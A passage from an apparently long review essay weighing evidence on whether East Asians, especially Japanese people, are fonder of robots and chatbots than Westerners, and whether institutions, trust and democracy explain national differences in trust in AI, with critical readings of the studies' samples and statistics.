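However, Ikari and colleagues found no difference between the two countries on scales of animism and anthropomorphism. They measured animism by asking how far participants agreed, for example, that a handmade object takes on part of its maker's soul. If Japanese people care more about robots because they are more animistic, they should have scored higher on animism.

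The countries did differ in how animism related to care. In Japan, more animistic people cared more about robots (a standardised slope of 0.19, meaning that care rose by 0.19 standard deviations for each standard deviation of animism). In the United States, they cared very slightly less (−0.06). Ikari and colleagues suggest that in a culture with a strong boundary around humanity, people may not welcome a robot that seems alive because it comes too close to that boundary. The cultural view can still hold, but as a claim about how animism relates to care for robots rather than how animistic people are.

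Anthropocentrism fits the original argument better. Americans scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on it than Japanese participants, and more anthropocentric Americans cared less about robots (the slope was −0.22, compared with about −0.05 in Japan). Ikari and colleagues call anthropocentrism the main driver of the difference between the countries. But multiplying the American slope by the gap in anthropocentrism gives 0.07 standard deviations, about a seventh of the gap in care. Most of the difference must come from something else. Exposure is an unlikely explanation, since the two samples reported equal experience of robots and robot-related media.

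Religion also had little influence. People with stronger religious beliefs cared slightly more about robots in Japan and slightly less in the United States, which fits the cultural view, but visits to temples, shrines or churches made no clear difference. Three-quarters of the Japanese sample said they were not religious.

Supporters of the view can fairly reply that the comparison may have left out the kind of animism their argument is about. Ikari and colleagues dropped the part of their animism scale that deals with divinity in nature because it was so closely tied to Shinto, which made the comparison fairer to Americans. It is also unclear how much disapproval of cruelty reveals about companionship, since someone may object to leaving a robot in the rain for the same reason they would object to leaving a bicycle there.

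### The same difference with chatbots

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from chatbots, which have no bodies. *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots* (Folk, Wu and Heine, 2025) reports two studies with 1,659 people on bonding with a chatbot. The first compared 419 students of East Asian descent with 256 of European descent at one Canadian university. The students rated how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a friend, a stranger and a chatbot. Both groups preferred the friend to the chatbot, but the preference was weaker among the East Asian students (1.60 standard deviations) than among the European ones (2.85). The gap between the stranger and the chatbot was also smaller among the East Asian students (0.23, compared with 0.99).

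The students then read the same friendly text exchange between a participant and a partner, but some learned that the partner was another participant and others that it was a chatbot. They also read that the participant had felt a close connection and could imagine a lasting friendship. Both cultural groups approved less and felt more unnerved when the partner was a chatbot, but the effect was smaller among the East Asian students. Since everyone studied at the same university, national laws and the local supply of robots are unlikely to explain the gap between the groups. East Asian students born outside Canada also expected to enjoy the chatbot a little more than those born there, which is consistent with a cultural influence.

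In their second, preregistered study, Folk and colleagues compared 360 Americans with 314 adults in China and 310 in Japan. Both Asian samples again expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot, relative to a friend or a stranger, more than the Americans did. The Chinese participants even preferred the chatbot to the stranger. A general liking for conversation or a habit of giving high ratings would not easily explain these differences, because the study compared each person's rating of the chatbot with the same person's ratings of humans.

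The Japanese results were much weaker on the other measures. Learning that the partner was a chatbot lowered approval about as much among Japanese participants as among Americans, while the drop among Chinese participants was not statistically significant. Neither Asian sample differed reliably from the Americans in how much the chatbot unnerved them. Japan therefore differed from the United States on only one of three measures, although most of the argument relies on Japan. Folk and colleagues note that social chatbots are especially common in China, where one, Xiaoice, has had over 600 million registered users.

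Folk and colleagues used a mediation analysis to find out why the countries differed. The analysis splits the gap in expected enjoyment between two countries into two parts. The first is how much more people in one country anthropomorphise technology, multiplied by how much expected enjoyment rises with anthropomorphism among people in the same country. The second is the gap that remains between people who anthropomorphise technology equally. The first part was statistically significant for both China and Japan, and it stayed significant when the researchers added animism, general anthropomorphism and exposure to advanced technology to the analysis.

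This control for exposure is weak because it was a single question about how much advanced technology people met in daily life, with nothing about chatbots in particular. Japanese participants also reported no more exposure than Americans, so exposure as measured could hardly have explained their greater expected enjoyment. Folk and colleagues measured everything at one time, so people who like talking to chatbots may come to see minds in them, rather than the reverse. Nobody in either study talked to a chatbot.

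The two largest studies also disagree. Folk and colleagues found more animism and general anthropomorphism in Japan than in the United States, while Ikari and colleagues, with about six times as many participants from the two countries, found no difference in either. Differences in the samples or questions may explain this. *Imagining Others' Minds* cites another study in which adults in both India and China anthropomorphised more than Americans. If that is right, the tendency isn't unique to East Asia.

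Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, base a different version of the argument on how people see themselves, rather than on spirits or human traits. In the "independent" model, which they associate with European Americans, a person acts on surroundings that are only a background. In the "interdependent" model, which they associate with China, a person is connected to other people and to the physical world, and adjusts to both. Someone with the interdependent model may treat an AI system as active and even alive without thinking of it as human.

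Ge and colleagues asked 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people to imagine a future AI system, such as one that manages a home or monitors endangered species. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how important it was to have control over the system and to feel connected to it. Compared with European Americans, Chinese participants rated connection 1.20 points higher, about one standard deviation, and control 0.49 points lower. A habit of giving high ratings can't produce this pattern, because it would have raised both scores. African Americans fell between the other groups on connection, as Ge and colleagues had predicted from earlier research that found both models of the self among them.

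The comparison has weaknesses. The Chinese participants, whom Ge and colleagues recruited in Beijing, were on average nine years younger than the European Americans and more likely to be men (70% compared with 46%). The study included no Japanese participants. It also concerned an ideal AI, which may be quite different from one that people would trust today.

### Warmth to robots or to anything that seems to have a mind

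The argument combines several reasons why people in East Asia might feel warmer towards machines, and these reasons differ in what they imply about the effect of giving an AI a body. The table shows what each implies for the country-by-embodiment interaction, which is positive if a body raises trust more in East Asia than elsewhere.

| Reason for warmth | Agents it should favour | Expected interaction |
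|---|---|---|
| Spirits can live in physical things | Robots, even those that look nothing like people | Positive |
| There is no firm line between people and machines | Robots and software alike | Near zero |
| People readily see human traits in machines | Whichever agent seems more human | Positive for an android and a loan-scoring algorithm, possibly negative for a factory robot and a talkative chatbot |

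A physical body matters in itself only for the first reason, which has the least support. Japanese participants were less comfortable than Americans with both Jibo and Kuri in one experiment, and about equally comfortable with Kuri in the next. They should have been more comfortable than Americans if they were drawn to robots as physical things with a spirit.

The second reason is closest to what Yam and colleagues propose. They use "machines" to mean robots, algorithms and AI in general, so their account implies that East Asians are warmer to all of these and gives no reason to expect extra warmth to robots. The third reason fits both findings, that Japanese people are less averse to androids and that Chinese and Japanese people are open to chatbots.

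The Chinese participants in Ge and colleagues' study wanted a more active and sociable AI than the European Americans did, and a body was one part of that. One question asked whether an ideal AI should remain an abstract algorithm or have "a tangible representation of its existence", such as a physical body. Among the Chinese participants, 66% chose the tangible representation, compared with 28% of the European Americans. The Chinese participants also chose the livelier option more often in the other eight questions of this kind. Across all nine, the average gap was 45 percentage points. The largest was 58 points, on whether AI should have feelings and emotions, while the 38-point gap on having a body was among the smallest.

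Folk and colleagues go further and suggest that cultural differences may be largest for social AI such as chatbots. Feeling understood is central to an emotional bond, so seeing a mind in the machine should matter a great deal with social AI, and perhaps less with a physical robot. If so, the gap between East Asians and Westerners would be wider for chatbots than for robots, and the interaction would be negative, contrary to the popular belief about Japan and robots.

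In Nautilus' *How Human Is Human*, a Japanese roboticist makes the familiar contrast between Europeans, who think humans are special, and Japanese people, who feel humanity in natural things. He adds that people also communicate through gestures and eye contact, so text conversation cannot capture what a human is. A robot could give a sense of presence that a chatbot can't. This is a good reason to expect a body to matter for companionship, but people in Germany and the United States also use gestures and eye contact. For embodiment to affect acceptance differently across cultures, presence would have to matter more to people who feel humanity in things, and the roboticist offers no evidence that it does. One comparison points the other way. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2023) found that Japanese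 and Dutch participants had a similar implicit preference for humans over robots, whatever the robot's embodiment.

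## The view that East Asians are no fonder of robots than Westerners

Sceptics think Japan's reputation for loving robots has little to do with how most Japanese people feel. Several results support this view, including Diana and colleagues' finding that Japanese and Dutch participants had similar implicit preferences. When researchers ask people in Japan and in Western countries the same questions about robots, the Japanese are often no more positive, and sometimes less. Nearly all of this evidence concerns Japan, so it is weak evidence about attitudes in China and no evidence about attitudes in South Korea.

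### The early questionnaires

For *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (2005), Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues gave the NARS to 53 Japanese, 24 Dutch and 19 Chinese participants, most of them students. The Japanese participants worried significantly more than the others about the influence of robots on society, although the researchers had expected them to be particularly positive. The groups did not differ reliably on the other two parts of the scale. The Chinese participants all lived in the Netherlands, so they may not have been representative of people in China.

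Bartneck and colleagues suggested that Japanese people see more of robots and so know more about what robots can and cannot do. They had not measured experience with robots, so for their next study they sought out people who had plenty of it, fans of Sony's robot dog Aibo. In *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) analysed answers from 467 people of seven nationalities. They recruited about half at universities and the rest through online Aibo groups. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more negative attitudes.

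| Country | Participants | From Aibo groups, % | Dealing with robots | Influence on society | Robots with emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 63 | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| United Kingdom | 58 | 50 | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 135 | 60 | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 41 | 32 | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 109 | 38 | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 44 | 55 | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
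| Mexico | 21 | 24 | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

Bartneck and colleagues concluded that the Japanese are concerned about the impact of robots on society and particularly about robots with emotions. The averages support only the concern about emotions, and on that measure the Japanese differed significantly only from the Germans, by a barely significant margin. On the influence of robots on society, Japan had the third least negative average of the seven groups, and the Japanese were significantly less negative than the Germans. They were also less negative than the Germans and the Chinese about dealing with robots. Americans had the least negative average on both of these last two measures, but did not differ significantly from the Japanese.

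These results contradict the idea that the Japanese are uniquely fond of robots, but they don't show that the Japanese are unusually wary. Recruitment may also partly explain the ranking. Aibo fans, who were more positive than other participants, made up 63% of the Americans and 60% of the Japanese but only 38% of the Germans.

The study also gave little support to the idea that experience with robots makes people more worried about them. Among members of the Aibo groups, those who had played with an Aibo were less negative about dealing with robots and about robots' influence on society than those who had not. But people who already like robots are more likely to seek one out.

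### What people report and what they associate

Japanese people may know that their country is supposed to love robots and answer questionnaires accordingly. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008) therefore combined a questionnaire with two implicit association tests in *Does Japan really have robot mania?* They emailed random samples of academic staff at Indiana University and Osaka University, and 479 Americans and 237 Japanese took part. Participants sorted silhouettes of humanoid robots and people along with pleasant and unpleasant words in one test, and along with pictures of weapons and harmless objects in the other.

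About 95% of the Japanese participants were men, compared with 52% of the Americans, so the fairest comparison is between the men in each group.

| Measure | American men | Japanese men |
|---|---|---|
| Preference, from −3 (people) to 3 (robots) | −2.23 | −1.76 |
| Warmth towards robots, −5 to 5 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Warmth towards people, −5 to 5 | 1.23 | 1.22 |
| How safe robots feel, −5 to 5 | −0.51 | 0.02 |
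| Implicit link between robots and pleasant words (negative means a stronger link with people) | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Implicit link between robots and weapons (positive means a stronger link than with people) | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The Japanese men reported slightly warmer feelings towards robots than the American men did, by half a point on an 11-point scale. But both groups preferred people to robots, and the pleasant-word test showed no difference between the groups. MacDorman and colleagues concluded that the similarities were more striking than the differences and hardly suggested that Japan had "robot mania".

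That is fair, but four of the five measures that involve robots still favour Japan slightly. The Americans associated robots with weapons more strongly than the Japanese did. MacDorman and colleagues suggest this may be because American money has gone into military robots, while Japan has invested in social ones. They also point out that implicit tests don't reveal what people "really" believe, because someone can pick up an association from films or the news without sharing the attitude behind it.

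Participants may also have had different robots in mind. Those who said they were not at all familiar with robots felt warmer towards them (1.53) than everyone else (0.45). MacDorman and colleagues suggest that people who know little about robots picture robot characters from popular culture, whereas an engineer may picture a programmable arm in a laboratory.

### Two opposite results from Japan and Britain

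Two comparisons of Japan and the United Kingdom show how much the results can depend on the method. In *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome*, Syrdal, Nomura and colleagues asked 205 people in Japan and 130 in the UK to write in their own words how they felt about humanoid robots becoming widespread. The title refers to Kaplan's suggestion that Westerners see the creation of humanlike machines as breaking a taboo, which implies that the British respondents should have been more troubled than the Japanese.

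The British respondents were less troubled by robots than the Japanese. About 52% of the British answers contained nothing negative, compared with 29% of the Japanese ones. Japanese respondents were more likely to fear that robots would change how people think and relate to each other, for example by making them lazy (38% against 13%). But they were also more likely to name a specific benefit (47% against 27%).

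The answers on what robots should not do fit Kaplan's view better. Among respondents whose answers the researchers could classify, 71% of the British but only 41% of the Japanese ruled out tasks that call for human qualities, such as caring, teaching or making decisions. The rest mostly objected to robots being used for crime or war, which people would object to even if no robots were involved. So the Japanese expressed more worry about humanoids in general but were less inclined to reserve certain work for humans.

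The later study, *Differences on Social Acceptance of Humanoid Robots between Japan and the UK* (Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn), surveyed 100 people in each country in early 2014, and this time the British were more negative. Nationality accounted for about 11% of the variation in negative feelings towards humanoids, a sizeable share for a single factor.

Recruitment could explain the reversal. In the earlier study, the British questionnaires spread through acquaintances of people who had volunteered for robot experiments, a group that probably likes robots more than most. The Japanese respondents were company employees and students surveyed at the end of lectures. For the 2014 survey, the researchers used a commercial panel in both countries, with equal numbers of men and women and of people in their 20s and 50s. The later sampling is better, so the two studies together support the sceptics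 less than the first seemed to.

Nomura and colleagues' results also fit poorly with the religious version of the cultural argument. If Christianity makes humanlike machines disturbing, the British should have agreed more with the part of the questionnaire that included the statement "The development of humanoid robots is blasphemous", but the countries did not differ on this part. Religious commitment was not related to any of the scores in either country, although the researchers measured it with only one question.

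### A cleaning robot in Germany and Japan

The newest test used a cleaning robot, which people are unlikely to see as a companion. In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) studied how people feel about robots they happen to pass. They showed 176 Germans and 169 Japanese a picture of the autonomous robot, which was about a metre high, with a short description of meeting it in public. The main question was how far participants would accept such robots in their city, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely").

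The table gives the main result and some of the other ratings, all on scales from 1 to 7. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two populations had the same average.

| Rating | Germans | Japanese | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 5.74 | 5.44 | .045 |
| Trust | 5.25 | 5.00 | .039 |
| Expected enjoyment | 4.81 | 5.07 | .040 |
| Fear | 2.21 | 2.77 | under .001 |
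| Physical threat | 2.52 | 3.27 | under .001 |
| Emotional threat | 2.38 | 3.19 | under .001 |

Both groups were clearly willing to have the robot around. The Germans were more accepting by about 0.2 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen German participant would be more accepting than a randomly chosen Japanese participant only about 56% of the time. The gap in emotional threat was larger, at 0.55 standard deviations.

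Zeng and colleagues compared the countries on 21 ratings and report no correction for multiple comparisons. With 21 tests, about one should fall below .05 by chance if the countries are identical. The usual strict correction, which divides .05 by the number of tests, would require a p-value under .0024. The differences in fear and threat ratings meet that threshold easily, but those in acceptance and trust do not. This correction may be too harsh on acceptance, since it was the study's main question. Still, the evidence that Japanese participants felt more threatened is much stronger than the evidence that they accepted the robot less.

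Even the stronger result may partly reflect a habit of avoiding the ends of a scale, which would pull both high ratings, such as acceptance, and low ratings, such as fear, towards the middle. The Japanese answers roughly fit this pattern and also varied less on most questions. Expected enjoyment is an exception, because the Japanese average was higher than the German one and further from the midpoint.

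Zeng and colleagues note that an earlier comparison also found lower acceptance of two household robots in Japan than in Germany. It had only 36 Japanese participants, who liked the robots about as much as the Germans did and were no more anxious about them.

#### What predicted acceptance

Zeng and colleagues also tried to work out why people accepted the robot, using a statistical method that infers causes from the pattern of answers. It orders the ratings so that earlier ones can influence later ones but not the reverse. To choose the first rating, the method uses each candidate in turn to predict all the others and checks whether the prediction errors are unrelated to that candidate. It then removes the first rating's influence from the rest and repeats the search among them. The order had to be the same for both countries, but the strength of each link could differ.

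In both countries, acceptance depended directly and equally strongly (0.24) on social norms, meaning whether people thought others would approve of such robots. In Germany, the other direct influences were usefulness (0.25), interest (0.25) and anger (−0.18). In Japan, they were trust (0.31), surprise (0.16) and fear (−0.25). Zeng and colleagues describe the German pattern as functional and emotional, and the Japanese one as based on trust and emotion.

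The contrast is weaker than these labels suggest. When Zeng and colleagues included indirect influences, such as trust affecting acceptance through other ratings, trust and social norms had the largest positive effects in both countries. They also kept any link that appeared in more than half of 5,000 random resamples of the data. A link might therefore be kept in one country at 51% and dropped in the other at 49%, with almost no real difference between them.

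It is also risky to call any of these links causal. Participants answered every question in one sitting, and the researchers placed acceptance last in the causal order before the analysis began. The method therefore could not find that acceptance influences trust, although people who are happy to have cleaning robots in their city may well rate them as trustworthy for that reason. It also assumes that no unmeasured factor affects several answers at once, but a general liking for new things or a good mood could raise interest, trust and acceptance together. To show that trust causes acceptance, researchers would have to change how trustworthy the robot seems, for instance by telling some participants about its safety record, and see whether acceptance changes too.

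### How Japan got its reputation

Several historians and anthropologists argue that government, industry and engineers created Japanese people's reputation for being especially fond of robots. In *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'*, Šabanović (2014) treats much of Japan's robot culture as "invented tradition", a historian's term for recent practices that people present as ancient. She draws on four months at a Japanese robotics institute and interviews at 16 other laboratories.

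Her examples include the *karakuri*, clockwork dolls from the Edo period (1600–1867). At the 2005 World Expo in Aichi, the organisers displayed several at the entrance to the Robot Pavilion as forerunners of modern robots. But the dolls had been largely forgotten until the 1960s, when they became useful evidence against the charge that Japan's technology depended on foreign inventions. In the 1930s, popular pictures in Japan showed robots as threatening machines arriving from abroad.

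Paro, a therapy robot that looks like a baby seal, has a similar story. Each one comes with a birth certificate naming Nanto City as its birthplace, and its designer, Takanori Shibata, compares its manufacture to the city's traditional crafts. Šabanović points out that this account omits the other places where Shibata and his colleagues developed Paro from 1993 onwards, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Zurich.

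Engineers have supplied some of the best-known cultural explanations for Japan's acceptance of robots. The roboticist Atsuo Takanishi (2011), in *Humanoid Robots, and the Culture and History of the Japanese People*, appeals to *karakuri*, manga, religion and the way Japanese people use their brains. MacDorman and colleagues report that Japanese researchers often cited Shinto animism as an explanation, but that none admitted to believing in it. But Mori and the android designer Hiroshi Ishiguro both dismissed the connection with Shinto in interviews in 2017.

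The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson emphasises politics. Her article *Robots of the Rising Sun* (The American Interest, 2010) describes fierce opposition in Japan to trade agreements that would have brought in foreign workers, and argues that limiting the number of foreigners sustains a myth of ethnic homogeneity. Household robots offer a government a way to deal with an ageing population without more immigration. According to a review by The Japan Society, her later book argues that Shinzō Abe's government used talk of innovation in its robot plans to reinforce conservative and patriarchal values.

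Official enthusiasm for robots may not reflect what users want. *Staging the Robot*, based on 14 months in robotics laboratories in Japan and the UK, concludes that state, industry, media and academic accounts of care robots often overlook the people expected to use them. This would explain why people in a country famous for its robots can give lukewarm answers about them in surveys.

However, the idea that the artificial is continuous with nature is older than the post-war robot industry. *Japan's First Robot* describes Gakutensoku, a humanoid built in 1928 by Makoto Nishimura, an editorial writer for an Osaka newspaper. MacDorman and colleagues recount that in the same year Nishimura called humans the children of nature and artificial humans its grandchildren. But he unveiled his robot at an exposition honouring the emperor's coronation, and one journalist's words are poor evidence of what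 ordinary people felt.

Ordinary people may also have helped to build the tradition, which *How Does Culture Travel?* (Sonia Zhang, 2023) describes as a joint effort of the state, roboticists and consumers. More importantly, even a recent tradition can influence people. A child who grew up with Astro Boy may feel warmly towards robots whether or not the character has anything to do with Shinto. The historical argument therefore undermines the claim that Japanese attitudes are ancient, but it does not show that they are no different from Western ones.

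Comparing generations is one way to test the influence of a recent tradition. In Japan, Nomura and colleagues found no significant difference between people in their 20s and people in their 50s in their negative feelings about humanoids or their expectations of them. But both groups were young enough to have grown up with Astro Boy, which first appeared in 1951. A better test would need people who reached adulthood before then, and very few of them are still alive.

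The Expo, the government plans and the comics promoted robots, not disembodied AI such as loan-scoring algorithms. If they changed attitudes, they should have made people warmer to machines with bodies in particular, which would make the country-by-embodiment interaction positive for Japan. They give no reason to expect an interaction if they mostly created an image for officials and foreign journalists.

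### Unease and attachment

Defenders of the cultural view can reply that these studies did not test their claim, which concerns robots as companions and carers rather than, for example, a cleaning machine in a railway station. The Germans' slightly more favourable response to that machine is compatible with the Japanese being more open to a robot that keeps someone company.

The measures are a bigger problem. According to Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues, the NARS was based on what people wrote about their anxieties towards robots. A low score therefore shows a lack of unease, but not necessarily fondness. Someone with no interest in robots could score lower than someone who loves their robot pet but worries about its effect on their children.

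People can be both uneasy and enthusiastic about robots. Among Japanese respondents in their 20s in Nomura and colleagues' survey, those with more negative feelings about humanoids also expected more of them (a correlation of 0.38). Among British respondents in their 50s, those with more negative feelings expected less (a correlation of −0.40). In Zeng and colleagues' study, too, the Japanese felt more threatened by the cleaning robot but expected to enjoy it more. A questionnaire that covers only unease would miss this enthusiasm and could make the Japanese seem less fond of robots than they are.

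*Living with Robots, Life with Robots* (Gray, 2026) describes a kind of attachment that these surveys don't measure. Gray's fieldwork covers Robot Friendly, a Japanese scheme in which shops and cafés display a blue sticker to show that customers may bring their robots. One of the scheme's ambassadors, a man of retirement age in Tokyo, lives with his wife and a Lovot, a small robot designed for affection. He had worried that he couldn't keep loving it, but four years later he told Gray, "I couldn't live without her". He also said he knew its heart was the work of a computer.

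Gray objects that critics such as Robertson and Šabanović mainly pick apart talk of culture, when the people who talk this way are also using it to make a place for robots in daily life. This is a reasonable point about the scheme's members. But an ambassador for robot owners is about as unrepresentative as an Aibo fan, and his devotion can't show that such attachment is more common in Japan without similar fieldwork among Western owners of robot pets.

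The sceptics have the stronger case about general fondness for robots. Differences between Japan and Western countries are mostly small, and their direction depends on the robot, the question and the sample. But the sceptics have hardly measured attitudes to robots as companions, so there could still be a difference there, and the British reluctance to give robots caring work suggests that one may exist. None of these studies covered software agents, so they can't show whether having a body affects acceptance more in Japan than in the West.

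## The view that institutions, income and experience explain the differences

People in poorer and less democratic countries often report more positive attitudes to AI. Supporters of a third view attribute this to people's circumstances, such as whether they trust the officials AI might replace, how they expect AI to affect their incomes, and how much they have used it.

In *WEIRD?*, Howell (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 31 countries. The title refers to societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. People in countries with more education and higher incomes said they understood AI less, were less willing to trust it and expected it to change their lives less. In more democratic countries, fewer people had positive views of AI. Howell suggests, among other possible explanations, that people with weak democratic institutions may prefer precise algorithms to inconsistent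 or corrupt officials.

### Distrust of people and officials

According to the substitution hypothesis, someone who needs a permit from an official who expects a bribe may prefer a program that treats every applicant alike, even a flawed one, if it is better than the official. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* cites research in which people from highly corrupt countries supported AI in decision-making more than people from less corrupt countries did. *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* suggests that people may also trust algorithmic judges more in countries where courts have a poor reputation, but all of its participants lived in the United States.

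*On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* (2026), published in *Informatik-Spektrum*, combines World Values Survey data on how far people trust each other with data on trust in AI from the survey by Gillespie and colleagues. Across 38 countries, trust in AI tended to be higher where people trusted each other less (correlation −0.346, p = .033). The rank correlation was −0.406 (p = .011). A regression based on the median slope between pairs of countries, which limits the influence of unusual countries, also gave a negative relationship. The article concludes that AI can compensate for people and institutions that seem untrustworthy.

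This correlation is moderate, with trust in other people accounting for about 12% of the variation between countries in trust in AI. If both measures roughly follow a bell curve, the country with less trust between people has more trust in AI in about 61% of random pairs. With only 38 countries, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.60 to −0.03, so the true relationship could be strong or almost nonexistent. Countries with little trust between people also tend to be poorer and have younger populations, and either of those differences could be the real reason for the correlation.

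Even a perfect correlation between countries would not show that distrustful individuals trust AI more. The invented figures below, on a scale from 1 to 7, show how the pattern between countries can differ from the pattern among individuals.

| Invented country | Share of people who trust others | Their trust in AI | Everyone else's trust in AI | National average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
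| B | 20% | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.3 |

In both countries, people who trust others trust AI 0.4 points more than people who don't. Yet average trust in AI is higher in country B, where far fewer people trust others, because something else (perhaps more experience with AI) raises everyone's trust in AI there. Drawing conclusions about individuals from national averages is called the ecological fallacy.

Substitution is a claim about individuals, and much of the evidence on individuals goes against it. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) used newer World Values Survey data from 24 countries, in which 33,803 people judged whether AI was good or bad for humanity. People who found others trustworthy were more likely to judge AI favourably, the opposite of the pattern across countries. However, people with more confidence in government than their compatriots could be less favourable, which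 would be consistent with AI substituting for officials. The strongest predictor by far was the belief that science and technology make the world better. Respondents were not asked whether they wanted AI to replace anyone, so Flanders and Nungsari do not claim to have identified substitution or its opposite.

The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* reports that individuals who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with high trust are not necessarily more optimistic. In Taiwan, low trust in government and companies went with low trust in AI, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025). Christian Montag and colleagues found no significant correlation between trust in humans and trust in AI, according to PsyPost's *Neuroimaging study finds trust toward humans and trust toward artificial intelligence are unrelated*.

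Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues (2024), in *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?*, asked 17,000 people in 16 rich countries which reasons for using algorithms in government they supported. One reason was to stop officials' biases from influencing decisions, which closely matches the idea of substitution. People with populist attitudes were less supportive of this and other fairness reasons, even though they might seem the most likely to distrust officials.

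Some experiments support substitution. In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024), Molina and Sundar had participants judge decisions to flag social media posts as hate speech or suicidal. Flanders and Nungsari cite the results as direct evidence that distrust of humans can increase trust in AI. Sidhu and colleagues describe an experiment on red-light cameras in which Black Americans supported automated decisions more than white Americans did when the researchers drew attention to the racial make-up of the local police. In medicine, though, distrust seems to have a weaker effect. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* cites research in which people who trusted the medical system preferred a human doctor to an AI, while people who trusted it less had no preference.

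The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that only 38% agreed when the project asked whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than those representatives. Presumably, many people who trust a chatbot more than a politician don't want the chatbot to govern.

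Who controls the AI also matters. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) compared Denmark, where 67% of people tend to trust the national parliament, with Romania, where 25% do. Trust in AI was about the same, at 3.8 out of 7 in Denmark and 4.1 in Romania. But only about 43% of Romanians were confident that their government would develop and use AI in the public interest, compared with 71% of Danes. Someone who distrusts the state has little reason to trust a program the state runs, so substitution should work best for AI that officials do not control.

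### Respect for authority and confidence in government

People who readily accept decisions from people in authority may also accept them from a machine. *A Machine Learning Model for Understanding Trust in AI* (2024), a research summary on Peking University's website, describes a deep learning model that predicts each country's trust in AI from 554 values, using data from 153,828 people. Predicted and actual trust correlated at 0.88. The most important predictor was respect for authority, a key part of "power distance", the degree to which people accept unequal power. Four further studies, including experiments, linked power distance to greater trust in and support for AI.

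This explanation can account for differences within East Asia, which are hard to explain by shared traditions. According to the summary, China has the highest trust in AI of any major economy, Japan and South Korea have the lowest, and the United States and Australia are in between. *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* also found relatively low trust in Japan, as well as in the United States and the United Kingdom. But Japan's low position is uncertain, since it ranked third of the twelve countries in Cvetkovic and colleagues' survey.

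The correlation of 0.88 is less impressive than it looks because the model had more inputs than trust scores to predict. Each country has only one score, however many people supplied the values. Such a model can fit almost any set of scores, so it should be judged by how well it predicts scores for countries that the researcher left out of its training. The ranking of predictors also cannot establish a cause, because respect for authority may be a proxy for income or the type of government.

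Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, compared attitudes in Gillespie and colleagues' 47 countries with a 0-to-10 democracy index. Democracy alone accounted for 47% of the variation in trust in AI, about four times the share that the 38-country study implies for trust in other people. Trust was 0.18 points lower for each extra point of democracy. Democracy also accounted for 35 to 40% of emerging economies' lead over advanced ones.

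Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who are used to opaque decisions by their rulers may object less to opaque decisions by a machine, or may have learned to defer to authority. The link between less democratic government and more favourable views of AI held when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, and when they left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. After they adjusted for age, sex, education, income and AI literacy, the link with trust shrank to 0.04 points and was no longer statistically significant, although smaller links with acceptance and perceived trustworthiness remained. The adjusted estimates are fragile because they use 11 predictors for 47 countries. People in authoritarian countries may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

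Confidence in government is different from deference to it, and can exist in a democracy. Poushter and colleagues report that 89% of people in India trust their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 22% in Greece. About two-thirds or more of Germans also trust their country to do this, yet Germans report little trust in AI itself, so trust in the regulator is not enough to produce trust in AI. Lucau and colleagues point out that in Gillespie and colleagues' own statistical model, which pools individuals from all 47 countries, confidence in the organisations that develop AI and in its regulation has the largest coefficient (0.62), well above perceived benefits (0.23) and knowledge of AI (0.11). This is not very surprising, since trusting the makers of AI and trusting AI are almost the same attitude.

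The main evidence against this group of explanations is *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, by Dong, Conway and colleagues. They asked 500 people in each country how afraid they were of AI working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. The rule of law, national income and power distance did not correlate significantly with fear of AI in any of the six jobs. However, with only 20 countries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.35, a study of this size would detect it only about a third of the time.

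Beliefs about what AI can be like did predict fear. This is more of a problem for the view, because institutions, income and experience were supposed to explain the differences without such beliefs. Participants rated how much each job requires eight traits, such as warmth and fairness, and how far AI at its full potential could have them. The more of a job's requirements they thought AI could meet, the less they feared it in that job. This match between required and perceived traits accounted for about 40% of the variation in average fear across countries and jobs, or 15% after Dong and colleagues allowed for some jobs causing more fear than others. But the pattern did not hold in China, Japan and Turkey, the three countries with the least fear.

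### Economic gains, job losses and labour shortages

People in a fast-growing economy may see AI as a way to catch up with richer countries, while people in a rich country may feel they have more to lose. Romanians, for instance, expected somewhat more benefit from AI than Danes did (3.7 against 3.3 out of 5).

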